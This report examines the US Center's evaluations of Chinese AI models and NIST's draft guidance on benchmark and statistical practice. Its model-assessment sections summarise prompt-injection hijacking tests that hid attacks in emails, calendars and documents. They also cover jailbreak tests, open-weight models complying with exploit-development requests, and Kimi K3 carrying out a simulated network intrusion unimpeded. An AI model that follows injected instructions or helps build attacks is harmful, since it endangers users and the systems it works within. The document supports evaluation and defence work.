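A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and the chance rises as ability increases. The Center estimated abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It then put ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

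V4 Pro scored 800 points (give or take 28), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. The method predicts that on a task V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

Finally, the Center plotted ability against release date and fitted a trend line to each country's leading models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and the American line tended to be about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

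This method can combine tests of very different difficulty, including older ones that were not run on every model. But it reduces a model to one number, and V4 Pro's gap varied widely by field. It was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, where both had nearly perfect scores. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The eight-month figure is an average across fields, so a different choice of fields would give a different result. The Center also ran only part of the main cyber benchmark on V4 Pro and used the statistical model to estimate the full score of 32%.

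DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The Center attributed the discrepancy to the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while the Center had fixed its list in advance and included two tests that developers could not easily have trained on, PortBench and a restricted set of abstract puzzles. V4 Pro did poorly on both. The Center also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark, which makes it unlikely that a faulty installation lowered the model's scores.

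The cost results reversed the 2025 finding. The Center excluded American models that were clearly weaker or clearly more expensive per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison counts only tasks that both models solved, and leaves out two of the nine benchmarks for technical reasons.

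### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The Center published its results a month later in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The table below gives scores on four of the assessment's nine benchmarks. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hard hacking puzzles. In ExploitBench, the model gets a known flaw in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and has to turn it into the most powerful attack it can.

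| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

The Center matched GLM-5.2's overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those matches imply gaps of about six months and four months, though the Center didn't state a gap in months this time. The overall gap with US models is two months smaller than V4 Pro's, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the Center had dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak fields, from the test and added ExploitBench. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

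The Center tested hijacking much more thoroughly than its earlier announcement had described. It ran 31 publicly known attacks, with four malicious goals and three hiding places (emails, calendar entries and documents). For each combination, it picked the attack that worked best on practice cases, as a real attacker would, and then scored it on new ones. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The Center then had an automated system search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test used only one malicious goal and one hiding place, so it is weaker evidence than the first. The Center judged GLM-5.2 "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. GLM-5.2 did far better than DeepSeek had in 2025, which shows that weak resistance to hijacking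 is not a fixed trait of Chinese models.

GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the Center tried the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when the Center asked it to develop working attacks on ten ExploitBench tasks without any malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. The Center checked only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right, so the biology result doesn't show how much the answers would help a user. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can also remove its refusals, and the Center described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

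### Kimi K3's cyber abilities

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the Center and the British institute published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It covers only two main tests because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most dangerous outcome on this benchmark is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the target run any program. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

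For the other test, the institutes gave the model a foothold in a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier testing had finished it in six and seven.

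An attacker can keep trying, even with a success rate as low as one in ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial access and told it to attack. They noted that their test network was easier than a real target because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the end. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

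The institutes called the results preliminary and did not estimate how many months K3 is behind the leading models. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in these results but 21.4% in the Center's report two weeks earlier, which stated a margin of 0.9 points. Small changes in set-up may therefore move a score by more than the published margin, although a difference of this size could not explain the gap between K3 and the leading models.

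The British institute had separately measured the gap between open-weight and closed models, using simulated networks and short tests of specific hacking skills at four levels of difficulty. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) summarizes the institute's finding that the gap in cyber ability had shrunk during 2026. K3's large deficit is compatible with that finding, since both open-weight and closed models were improving and the newest American models had just moved ahead again.

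### Were the comparisons political or uneven?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford accuses NIST of turning open science into a "security scare". He points out that the 2025 report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. The hijacking test showed that outsiders could easily misdirect DeepSeek's agents, which is a security weakness but not evidence that the models secretly serve China. Lutnick blurred this distinction when he cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The Center was more careful, and MeriTalk quotes its warnings that the measurements had "methodological limitations" and that the report did not assert any model's superiority in general.

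The choice of models was political in the sense that the White House made it. NIST said the DeepSeek evaluation responded to the Action Plan, which told the Center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. These reports use American models as a basis for comparison, so readers learn much more about the faults of Chinese models than about the faults of American ones.

But the reports show little sign that the Center distorted its results to fit. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. It also ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a special prompt from Z.ai; the scores would have been 5–10% lower without it.

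The complaint about uneven conditions is stronger, and most of the evidence for it comes from the Center's own disclosures. To measure ability, the Center used versions of the closed American models with their outer safety filters switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. It switched the filters back on to measure security and refusals, but tested the Chinese models without any added protection. This is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers or pay for an American service. It is weaker evidence of whether one model is inherently safer than another, because a company could add filters to GLM-5.2 as well. An American open-weight model would have been a fairer match, but the main results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't include one.

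The Center capped the tokens an agent could use on each task at the same level for every model, which may also have lowered some models' scores more than others'. A model that reasons at length reaches the cap sooner, so its score may understate what an attacker could get from it by letting it run longer.

The Kimi K3 assessment also doesn't name the leading American models it compares Kimi K3 with, so outsiders can't rerun the comparison. The Center had urged evaluators to explain how they check their logs when they publish agent scores, but its own reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give no rates of cheating.

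## Winter 2025 to 2026: a research agenda and a draft guide to benchmark testing

Most doubts about the Center's comparisons of Chinese and American models concern method, such as which tests to include, how many tokens to allow and how much a score reveals about an ability. Over the winter of 2025–26 the Center took up such questions in two documents, one listing unsolved problems in AI measurement and the other a draft guide for people who run benchmarks.

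### The Center's open questions

Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on the Center's research blog, that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. The post groups a selection of open questions under three headings. Quality Digest (2026) republished it on January 27.

Under validity, Keller and colleagues ask whether tests measure the abilities their makers say they measure, whether the results carry over to other tasks, and how well pre-release tests predict what happens after release. They also ask how to judge an existing benchmark from public information, how to measure how much of it a model saw in training, and when evaluators can trust one AI system to grade another.

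The questions about interpretation concern what a reader may conclude from a score. Some reports leave out error bars, and others give no human baseline, although the accuracy of an AI diagnostic tool means little to someone who doesn't know how accurate physicians are. The Center also wanted better ways to combine the results of different tests. It attempted this a few months later, when it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be eight months behind the leading American models.

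The remaining questions are about measurement in real use. They cover how to track long exchanges between people and AI systems, and how to measure the effect of safeguards and the changes that AI causes over time, such as whether it helps people with physical tasks like laboratory work. Keller and colleagues add that evaluators rarely involve users, outside experts or the public.

The post contains no answers, priorities or dates, so by itself it does little to meet the Action Plan's request for new measurement science. But it gives outsiders something specific to check later work against. The draft guide deals mainly with validity and interpretation, and NIST left most work on post-deployment measurement until later in 2026.

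### Solving math problems and reasoning about mathematics

Keller and colleagues illustrate construct validity with an example from math testing. Evaluators often claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only how accurately it answers math problems.

Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 competition problems right, as graded by a program that checks only the final number. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that people usually report such a score because they expect it to generalize beyond those 100 problems. But the model could have scored 90 without much reasoning. It may have memorized the problems in training, or written a program that tried thousands of possible answers, which can work when the answer is a small whole number but won't produce a general proof. It may also have reached some correct numbers through faulty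 arguments, which the grading program didn't check.

A tester can check each of these explanations. If the model memorized the answers, its score should drop on equally hard problems written after its training ended. If it relied on trial and error, it should do worse without a tool for running code. Mathematicians can read its working and count the faulty arguments.

Comparing scores across benchmarks also helps show what each one measures. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning should correlate with scores on other reasoning tests (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

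If the score stays near 90 on new problems and the arguments are sound, the claim about reasoning is much better supported. If it drops to 60, the model may still reason well on some problems, but the original score overstated how well. The difference matters a great deal to a firm that wants help with new kinds of problem, though it may not matter to one that only needs correct final answers to familiar kinds.

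### NIST AI 800-2

On January 30, 2026, the Center released the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, use or independently test AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It draws on the Center's experience of evaluating frontier models with American companies. It sets out nine voluntary practices in three parts, which cover choosing a test, running it and reporting the results.

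To see what the practices are for, suppose a state labor department wants a chatbot to draft answers to questions about unemployment benefits, and caseworkers will check the drafts before sending them. The department has to choose between models A and B, and A's vendor advertises a higher score on a test of general knowledge.

#### Setting objectives and choosing benchmarks

Practice 1.1 is to define the objective. Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that evaluators should write down how they will use the results and what ability they want to assess. The department will use the results to choose a product, and it wants to assess how well each product answers claimants' questions under the state's current rules. Once staff have written this down, they can see that A's general-knowledge score is mostly irrelevant.

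They also need to decide whether they care about average performance or rare failures. The draft, as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), says that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". A chatbot that gives the wrong deadline could cost someone a month's income, so the department decides to count those errors separately.

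Practice 1.2 is to select benchmarks that fit the objective. Smith reports that evaluators should document what each candidate benchmark measures and whether it tests the ability directly or serves as a proxy. The department has 200 past questions, with answers, that it uses to train new caseworkers. These test the ability directly, but 50 of them are also on its public website, and either model may have learned the answers in training. The draft lists this risk, known as contamination, as something to check. The department drops the 50 public questions and keeps the other 150.

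#### Running the test

Practice 2.1 is to design the protocol, meaning every decision about how the test will run. Princeton University lists the four design principles in the draft:

- comparability between models
- external validity, or how closely the test resembles real use
- cost control
- performance optimization, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model does its best

These principles can conflict. If A's vendor works for a week on improving A's prompt while B runs on default settings, the test partly measures the vendor's effort. But a single prompt for both models may suit one of them better. The department lets each vendor try ten prompts and then uses the best one for the test.

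The vendors must not practice on the questions used for the final score. *Best Practice* (2026) calls such practice one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting a model to do its best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, published the guide in July 2026, building on the NIST draft. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score, though it adds that the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentage. With only 150 questions, that split would leave at most 45 for scoring, too few to tell two similar models apart, so the department uses 30 for tuning and 120 for scoring.

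According to Smith, the Center treats internet access as an especially important choice, because a model that is online can look up the answers. The real chatbot will search the state's rulebook, so the department gives both models the rulebook and blocks everything else. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that, for agents, the draft also covers the software around the model, rules for when to stop an open-ended task, and limits on tokens, time and cost.

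The other practices in this part are writing the test code (2.2), running the test and tracking the results (2.3), and debugging the test (2.4). The department labels each version of its code and records exactly which model it tested and who hosted it. The host matters because different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, as the International Network warns.

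On the first full run, A answers 102 of the 120 questions correctly (85%) and B answers 84 (70%). Staff then read the answers marked wrong for B and find that 12 are correct. B had written dates as "3 March", and the grading program accepted only "March 3". B's corrected score is 96 out of 120, or 80%. Without this check, the department would have bought A on the basis of a 15-point lead, 10 points of which came from the date format.

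#### Analyzing and reporting the results

Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis. According to Princeton University, the draft identifies two sources of random variation. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions would have produced a different score. On a simple calculation that treats the two scores as independent, A's lead is 5 percentage points, give or take about 10. The department can't tell which model is more accurate, so it can reasonably choose the cheaper one.

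Under Practice 3.2, evaluators share the details of the test and its data. They should consider publishing results for each question as well as the average. The Center describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The department can publish its method and scores, but its questions include details of real people's claims. Even if it anonymized the questions, publishing them would let developers train future models on them, which would spoil the test. Keller and colleagues had listed the effect of public release on later testing as an open question.

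Practice 3.3 is to make qualified claims. The department can say that it found no clear difference between the models on 120 past questions when both had the rulebook. Saying "Model A understands unemployment law better" would go far beyond that evidence. The department also has no evidence about how the models would handle questions in Spanish or rules that change next year.

### What the draft says benchmarks cannot do

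NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and recommends them particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or money. According to Smith's summary of the draft, the benchmarks work best on structured tasks with stable answers that a program can check. They are less useful when quality is a matter of opinion, when conditions keep changing, or when a person works alongside the AI system.

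The last limitation applies to the labor department, since caseworkers will check the chatbot's drafts. The department needs to know whether caseworkers make fewer mistakes with the chatbot than without it. They might catch most of its errors, or they might approve a confidently worded wrong answer that they would not have written themselves. The department could find out by giving the chatbot to half its caseworkers for a month and comparing the letters the two groups send.

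Frontier-risk testing has the same problem, as the gap between written biology tests and the laboratory trial showed. NIST said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, and on November 24 it opened a draft on uplift for comment (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

### Comments on the draft

The comment period ended on March 31, 2026. NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received, so most of those available to read are ones that the senders posted themselves. This makes it hard to know what the large AI companies, whose testing the guide could affect most, told the Center.

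The most detailed technical criticism came from four researchers at Princeton, Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Peter Kirgis and Arvind Narayanan. They praise the draft's structure but argue that it concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always fail on the same 30% of tasks, in which case its owner can keep those tasks for people. Another agent with the same accuracy might fail on different tasks each time, so nobody knows when to step in.

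The researchers had tested 14 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with serious technical faults but failed when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. The researchers called these findings preliminary because they had used a limited set of benchmarks.

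They wanted the Center to make reliability a fifth design principle, with repeated runs as a basic requirement. The draft mentions repeated runs mainly when discussing the trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also wanted evaluators to vary the wording of prompts and report how severe failures were.

Their case for measuring reliability is strong for an organization that plans to use an AI system. If model B gives two claimants different answers to the same question, the labor department should know before buying it. Running a 120-question test five times costs little, although running a long agent task five times may cost a lot. Reliability matters less in tests for misuse, where even one success in ten attempts, like Kimi K3's, is a danger.

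A different objection came from 18 civil rights and civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA). The alliance had used the draft to test whether language models that recommend homes steer buyers towards different neighborhoods by race. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the groups conclude that the most important decisions come in the first part of the guide, where evaluators choose what to measure. An evaluator can follow all the later practices and still miss discrimination if testing for it was not an objective.

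The trial also showed that automated scoring missed invented facts and faulty prompt templates that people found when they read the raw data. The alliance used an AI model as the grader, so the whole test could stop working if the company behind that model withdrew it.

NFHA and the other groups asked the Center to add tests for discrimination, fund benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending, and tell evaluators what to do when they find harm. Some of their demands use the word "require", which doesn't fit a voluntary guide. But the request to test for discrimination fits part of the Action Plan. Although the plan called for removing references to diversity from NIST's risk framework, it also called for agencies to be able to check that AI systems comply with existing law, which prohibits discrimination in housing.

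The Box Commons, a small group that works on standards for AI behavior, praised the coverage of agents but found no advice on how often to repeat a test after a model changes. It also wanted the Center to consider insurers and other readers who may not understand a confidence interval. Evaluators would have to solve both problems before anyone could use their results to certify a product.

No final version of AI 800-2 appears to have come out by early December 2026, eight months after comments closed, but the draft has had some influence. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said in February that the network's preliminary consensus on automated evaluations reflected many of the Center's efforts, including the draft. The network's July guide repeatedly refers readers to the draft for more detail.

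### How to tell whether such a guide works

In the same month as the draft, NIST published *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report it had commissioned from Julia Lane, an economist and professor emerita at New York University. The report covers how to find out whether AI standards have any effect. Lane found very little earlier work on this question for standards of any kind, partly because people tend to treat publishing a standard as the goal. The report deals with formal standards agreed by recognized bodies, but the same reasoning applies to AI 800-2, which is only a guide.

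Lane starts with what evaluators call a theory of change, an account of how an activity should lead to its goal. For AI 800-2, the theory might be that experts contribute time and research, which the Center turns into a guide. Testers would then adopt the guide, their reports would become more accurate, and buyers and officials would make better decisions. Each step can fail separately. For example, few testers might use the guide because most haven't heard of it, in which case publicity would help, or because they find it too complex, or because it came out after the technology had moved on.

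Lane regards adoption as the main outcome to measure and suggests tracking it through download counts, citations, surveys, and checks of whether published documents follow the standard. Citations are easy to count but can be misleading. The international network's guide cites AI 800-2 many times, but the Center founded the network, so those citations are weak evidence of demand from independent testers.

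Checking published documents is slower and more informative. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had released in spring 2025 against a different reporting framework, STREAM. Such reports remain public, so someone could still use them to establish how companies tested models before AI 800-2 existed.

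The Center's own reports would be a good place to start. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gave margins of error, as the draft recommends. But its Kimi K3 report did not name the American models, which seems to conflict with the draft's advice to share the details of a test.

Even widespread use of good practices wouldn't prove that the guide had caused it. Lane proposes comparing what happened with what would have happened without the standard (the counterfactual). Suppose that, among organizations that adopt AI 800-2, the share of test reports giving margins of error rises from 40% before the guide came out to 70% a year later. Among other organizations, the share rises from 20% to 40%.

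The adopters improved by 30 points, and the others improved by 20 without adopting the guide. The 10-point difference estimates the guide's effect, and economists call this kind of estimate a difference in differences. The adopters' current 30-point lead overstates that effect because they were already 20 points ahead before they adopted the guide.

The estimate is right only if both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Lane warns that organizations that choose to take part in voluntary standards may differ from the rest, and careful testers might have improved faster anyway, which would make the estimate too high. It could also be too low, because a tester who picks up the Center's practices from the international network's guide would count as a non-adopter.

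Margins of error are only a means to better decisions. To test whether the guide improves decisions, an evaluator could follow agencies that bought chatbots with the guide and agencies that bought them without it, and compare how often the chatbots' accuracy in use matched their test scores. Lane recommends collecting data before a standard takes effect and having independent outsiders do the evaluation. NIST can still arrange both while AI 800-2 is a draft.

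## Early 2026: a statistical method for reading test scores

The labor department couldn't tell which of its two models was more accurate, because Model A's 5-point lead had a margin of error of about 10 points. That margin treats the 120 test questions as a sample of all the questions claimants might ask. If the department had only wanted to compare the models on those 120 questions, the margin would have been smaller.

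On February 19, 2026, three weeks after the draft guide, NIST published a report on this choice, NIST AI 800-3. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. Three of its six authors had also written the Center's list of open questions.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

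Evaluators often report a single figure, the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answered correctly. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, explains that this figure can stand for either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions.

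NIST leaves the choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy to the evaluator, who should state it explicitly. A developer checking whether an update has worsened performance on a standard set of tasks may need only benchmark accuracy. The labor department needs generalized accuracy, because next month's claimants will ask new questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at Anthropic, had already treated test questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" and worked out the resulting margins of error. NIST added formal definitions of the two kinds of accuracy and compared ways of estimating them on a large set of current models.

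### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a model answers each of a benchmark's 200 questions ten times and gets 60% of the 2,000 answers right. Its success rate differs from question to question, with a variance of 0.16. It also sometimes gets the same question right on one run and wrong on another, with an average variance between runs of 0.08.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that results from chance. If only these 200 questions matter, the only source of chance is the variation between runs:

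√(0.08 / 2,000) ≈ 0.006

If the questions are a sample, a different 200 could have been easier or harder, so the variation between questions counts too:

√(0.16 / 200 + 0.08 / 2,000) ≈ 0.029

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from 58.8% to 61.2% for the model's benchmark accuracy and from 54.3% to 65.7% for its generalized accuracy.

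Miller warns against treating all 2,000 answers as independent, because ten answers to one question provide less information than one answer to each of ten questions. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.011, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and far too small for generalized accuracy.

Suppose a second model scores 63% on the same test, with the same variances. Whether its 3-point lead is real depends on what the tester wants to know.

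| Question about the 3-point lead | Margin of error (points) | Can the tester tell the models apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the second model better on these 200 questions? | ±1.8 | Yes |
| Is it better on similar questions, treating the two scores as independent? | ±8.0 | No |
| Is it better on similar questions, comparing the models question by question? | ±5.8 | No |

The last row uses a method that Miller recommends. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question removes some of the luck in choosing questions. The figure assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success rates. A 3-point lead on this test would be clear evidence of a general difference only if the correlation exceeded about 0.9.

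Running each question 100 times instead of ten would lower the standard error for generalized accuracy only from 0.029 to 0.028. Asking 2,000 different questions once each would take as many runs as the original test but cut the standard error to 0.011. The first few repeats help more, particularly when a model's answers vary from run to run. In Miller's own example, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest gap that a tester can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

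### What the regression models add

The calculations above need only averages and variances. NIST calls such methods "regression-free" and compares them with generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which other fields have long used but AI evaluators rarely do. A simple GLMM for one AI model has much the same form as the item response formula that the Center later used for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + d

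Here p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the model's ability, and d is how much easier or harder than usual a particular question is. The GLMM treats each question as a random draw from a population in which d is usually assumed to have a bell-shaped distribution. The evaluator estimates the spread of d, then averages p across the population to get the generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested GLMMs on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). The GLMMs produced scores similar to those from the regression-free methods, with narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy. Using them therefore wouldn't change a ranking much, but would show more clearly which gaps between models are real. On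 GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as in the invented example.

GLMMs get their extra precision from extra assumptions. NIST says that they work when evaluators specify them well, and that they offer some ways to check those assumptions. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of AI 800-3 on the site futureethics.ai, lists the cases in which the report favors GLMMs, including benchmarks that are not very large, evaluations of many models, and studies of why scores vary.

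GLMMs also reveal patterns that an average score hides. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the models found the questions, and questions labeled "expert" were typically about as hard for them as those labeled "undergrad - hard". Either people and AI models struggle with different questions, or the labels are unreliable. It would be worth checking which explanation is right before using such labels to claim that a model has reached expert level.

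In another result, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. "Penguins in a Table" asks about simple tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models' accuracy varied more from question to question on the table task, while on the logic task they were more likely to get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would therefore probably help more on the logic task. When the Princeton researchers asked the Center to put more weight on reliability, they wanted evaluators to report this kind of difference.

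### What a margin of error leaves out

Generalized accuracy depends on which questions count as similar, and few benchmarks are random samples of a larger set of questions. CAISI explains that GPQA-Diamond, for example, keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Its results generalize at best to other questions that would pass the same filter. A chemistry laboratory choosing an assistant cares about a different set of questions, and a regression model cannot correct for those the benchmark leaves out.

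Questions may also come in families. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small math model on problems made from templates, which keep the wording similar but change details such as the numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals, which don't account for the shared templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

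Less information is lost when questions from one source have less in common. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test that the Center uses, come from 12 software projects. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two of those projects provide about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Evaluators who know about such clusters can correct for them, for example by including a term for each source in a GLMM.

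Contamination is harder to correct. Suppose the model in the worked example had memorized 40 of the 200 questions and could answer only half of the rest. It would still score 60%, and the interval of 54.3% to 65.7% would exclude its true accuracy of 50% on new questions. A GLMM would classify the memorized questions as easy. The remedy is to use questions the developer has never seen, as NIST's July 2026 testing program does.

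Test conditions can shift a score too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as the combined result of the model, the benchmark version, the prompt, the computing budget and the grader. Z.ai's special prompt changed GLM-5.2's math scores by more than some of the margins the Center printed beside them, which describe chance variation under one set of conditions.

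The most serious limit for frontier-risk testing is that accuracy is an average. A chatbot that gives a disastrous answer once in every 1,000 replies would do so about twice in 2,000 test runs, which would lower its accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Testers would have about a one in seven chance of seeing no such answer. If the disasters happen only on a kind of question that the benchmark omits, more runs won't reveal them. Testers looking for rare failures have to search for them deliberately, as red teams do.

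*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) makes a related objection. It credits AI 800-3 with making benchmark statistics more rigorous but points out that accuracy, which is how often a model is right, doesn't measure whether anyone can catch its errors. The objection is fair, although NIST offered its method as a better way to read benchmark scores, not as a complete basis for deciding whether to use a model.

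### Small tests, many models and AI graders

Tests of dangerous capabilities are often small, because expert-written tasks are expensive and a long agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for margins of error is unreliable below a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often with fewer questions. When a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the formula gives a margin of zero. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that avoids this, or Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a starting assumption about plausible scores.

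This matters most near a safety threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model can solve 25% of a set of hazardous tasks, and the model solves nine out of 40, or 22.5%. The Wilson interval runs from about 12% to 38%, so the model's true rate may well be above 25%. In *HiBayES*, which describes a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should state such thresholds in terms of probability instead of comparing a single score with a fixed number.

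Their method is related to NIST's but is Bayesian. It groups questions within topics and topics within broader fields, and uses results from one group to inform estimates for similar groups, so it can work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. However, evaluators must choose starting assumptions, which affect the answer most when data are scarce. NIST's approach is less suited to such small tests. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), AI 800-3 covers only answers that are either right or wrong, and acknowledges that very small benchmarks limit what any method of its type can do.

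With enough comparisons between models, some gaps in their scores will look significant by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six similar models on 1,497 questions in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*. Five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, but only three still did after a standard correction for the number of comparisons.

When another AI model does the grading, its biases also affect the score. Researchers often check an AI grader against a sample of human grades and, if the two mostly agree, analyze the AI's grades as though people had given them. Arawjo's simulations show this is unsafe. On five-point scales, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers call "almost perfect". The solution is to use the human grades to estimate the AI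 grader's bias and correct the results for it.

### Have evaluators adopted the method?

The Center has adopted part of the method. Its July report on GLM-5.2 gives a standard error for most scores but doesn't cite AI 800-3 or specify which kind of accuracy the scores estimate. The standard errors for the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive match the formula that treats the tasks as a sample, so the Center seems to have estimated generalized accuracy.

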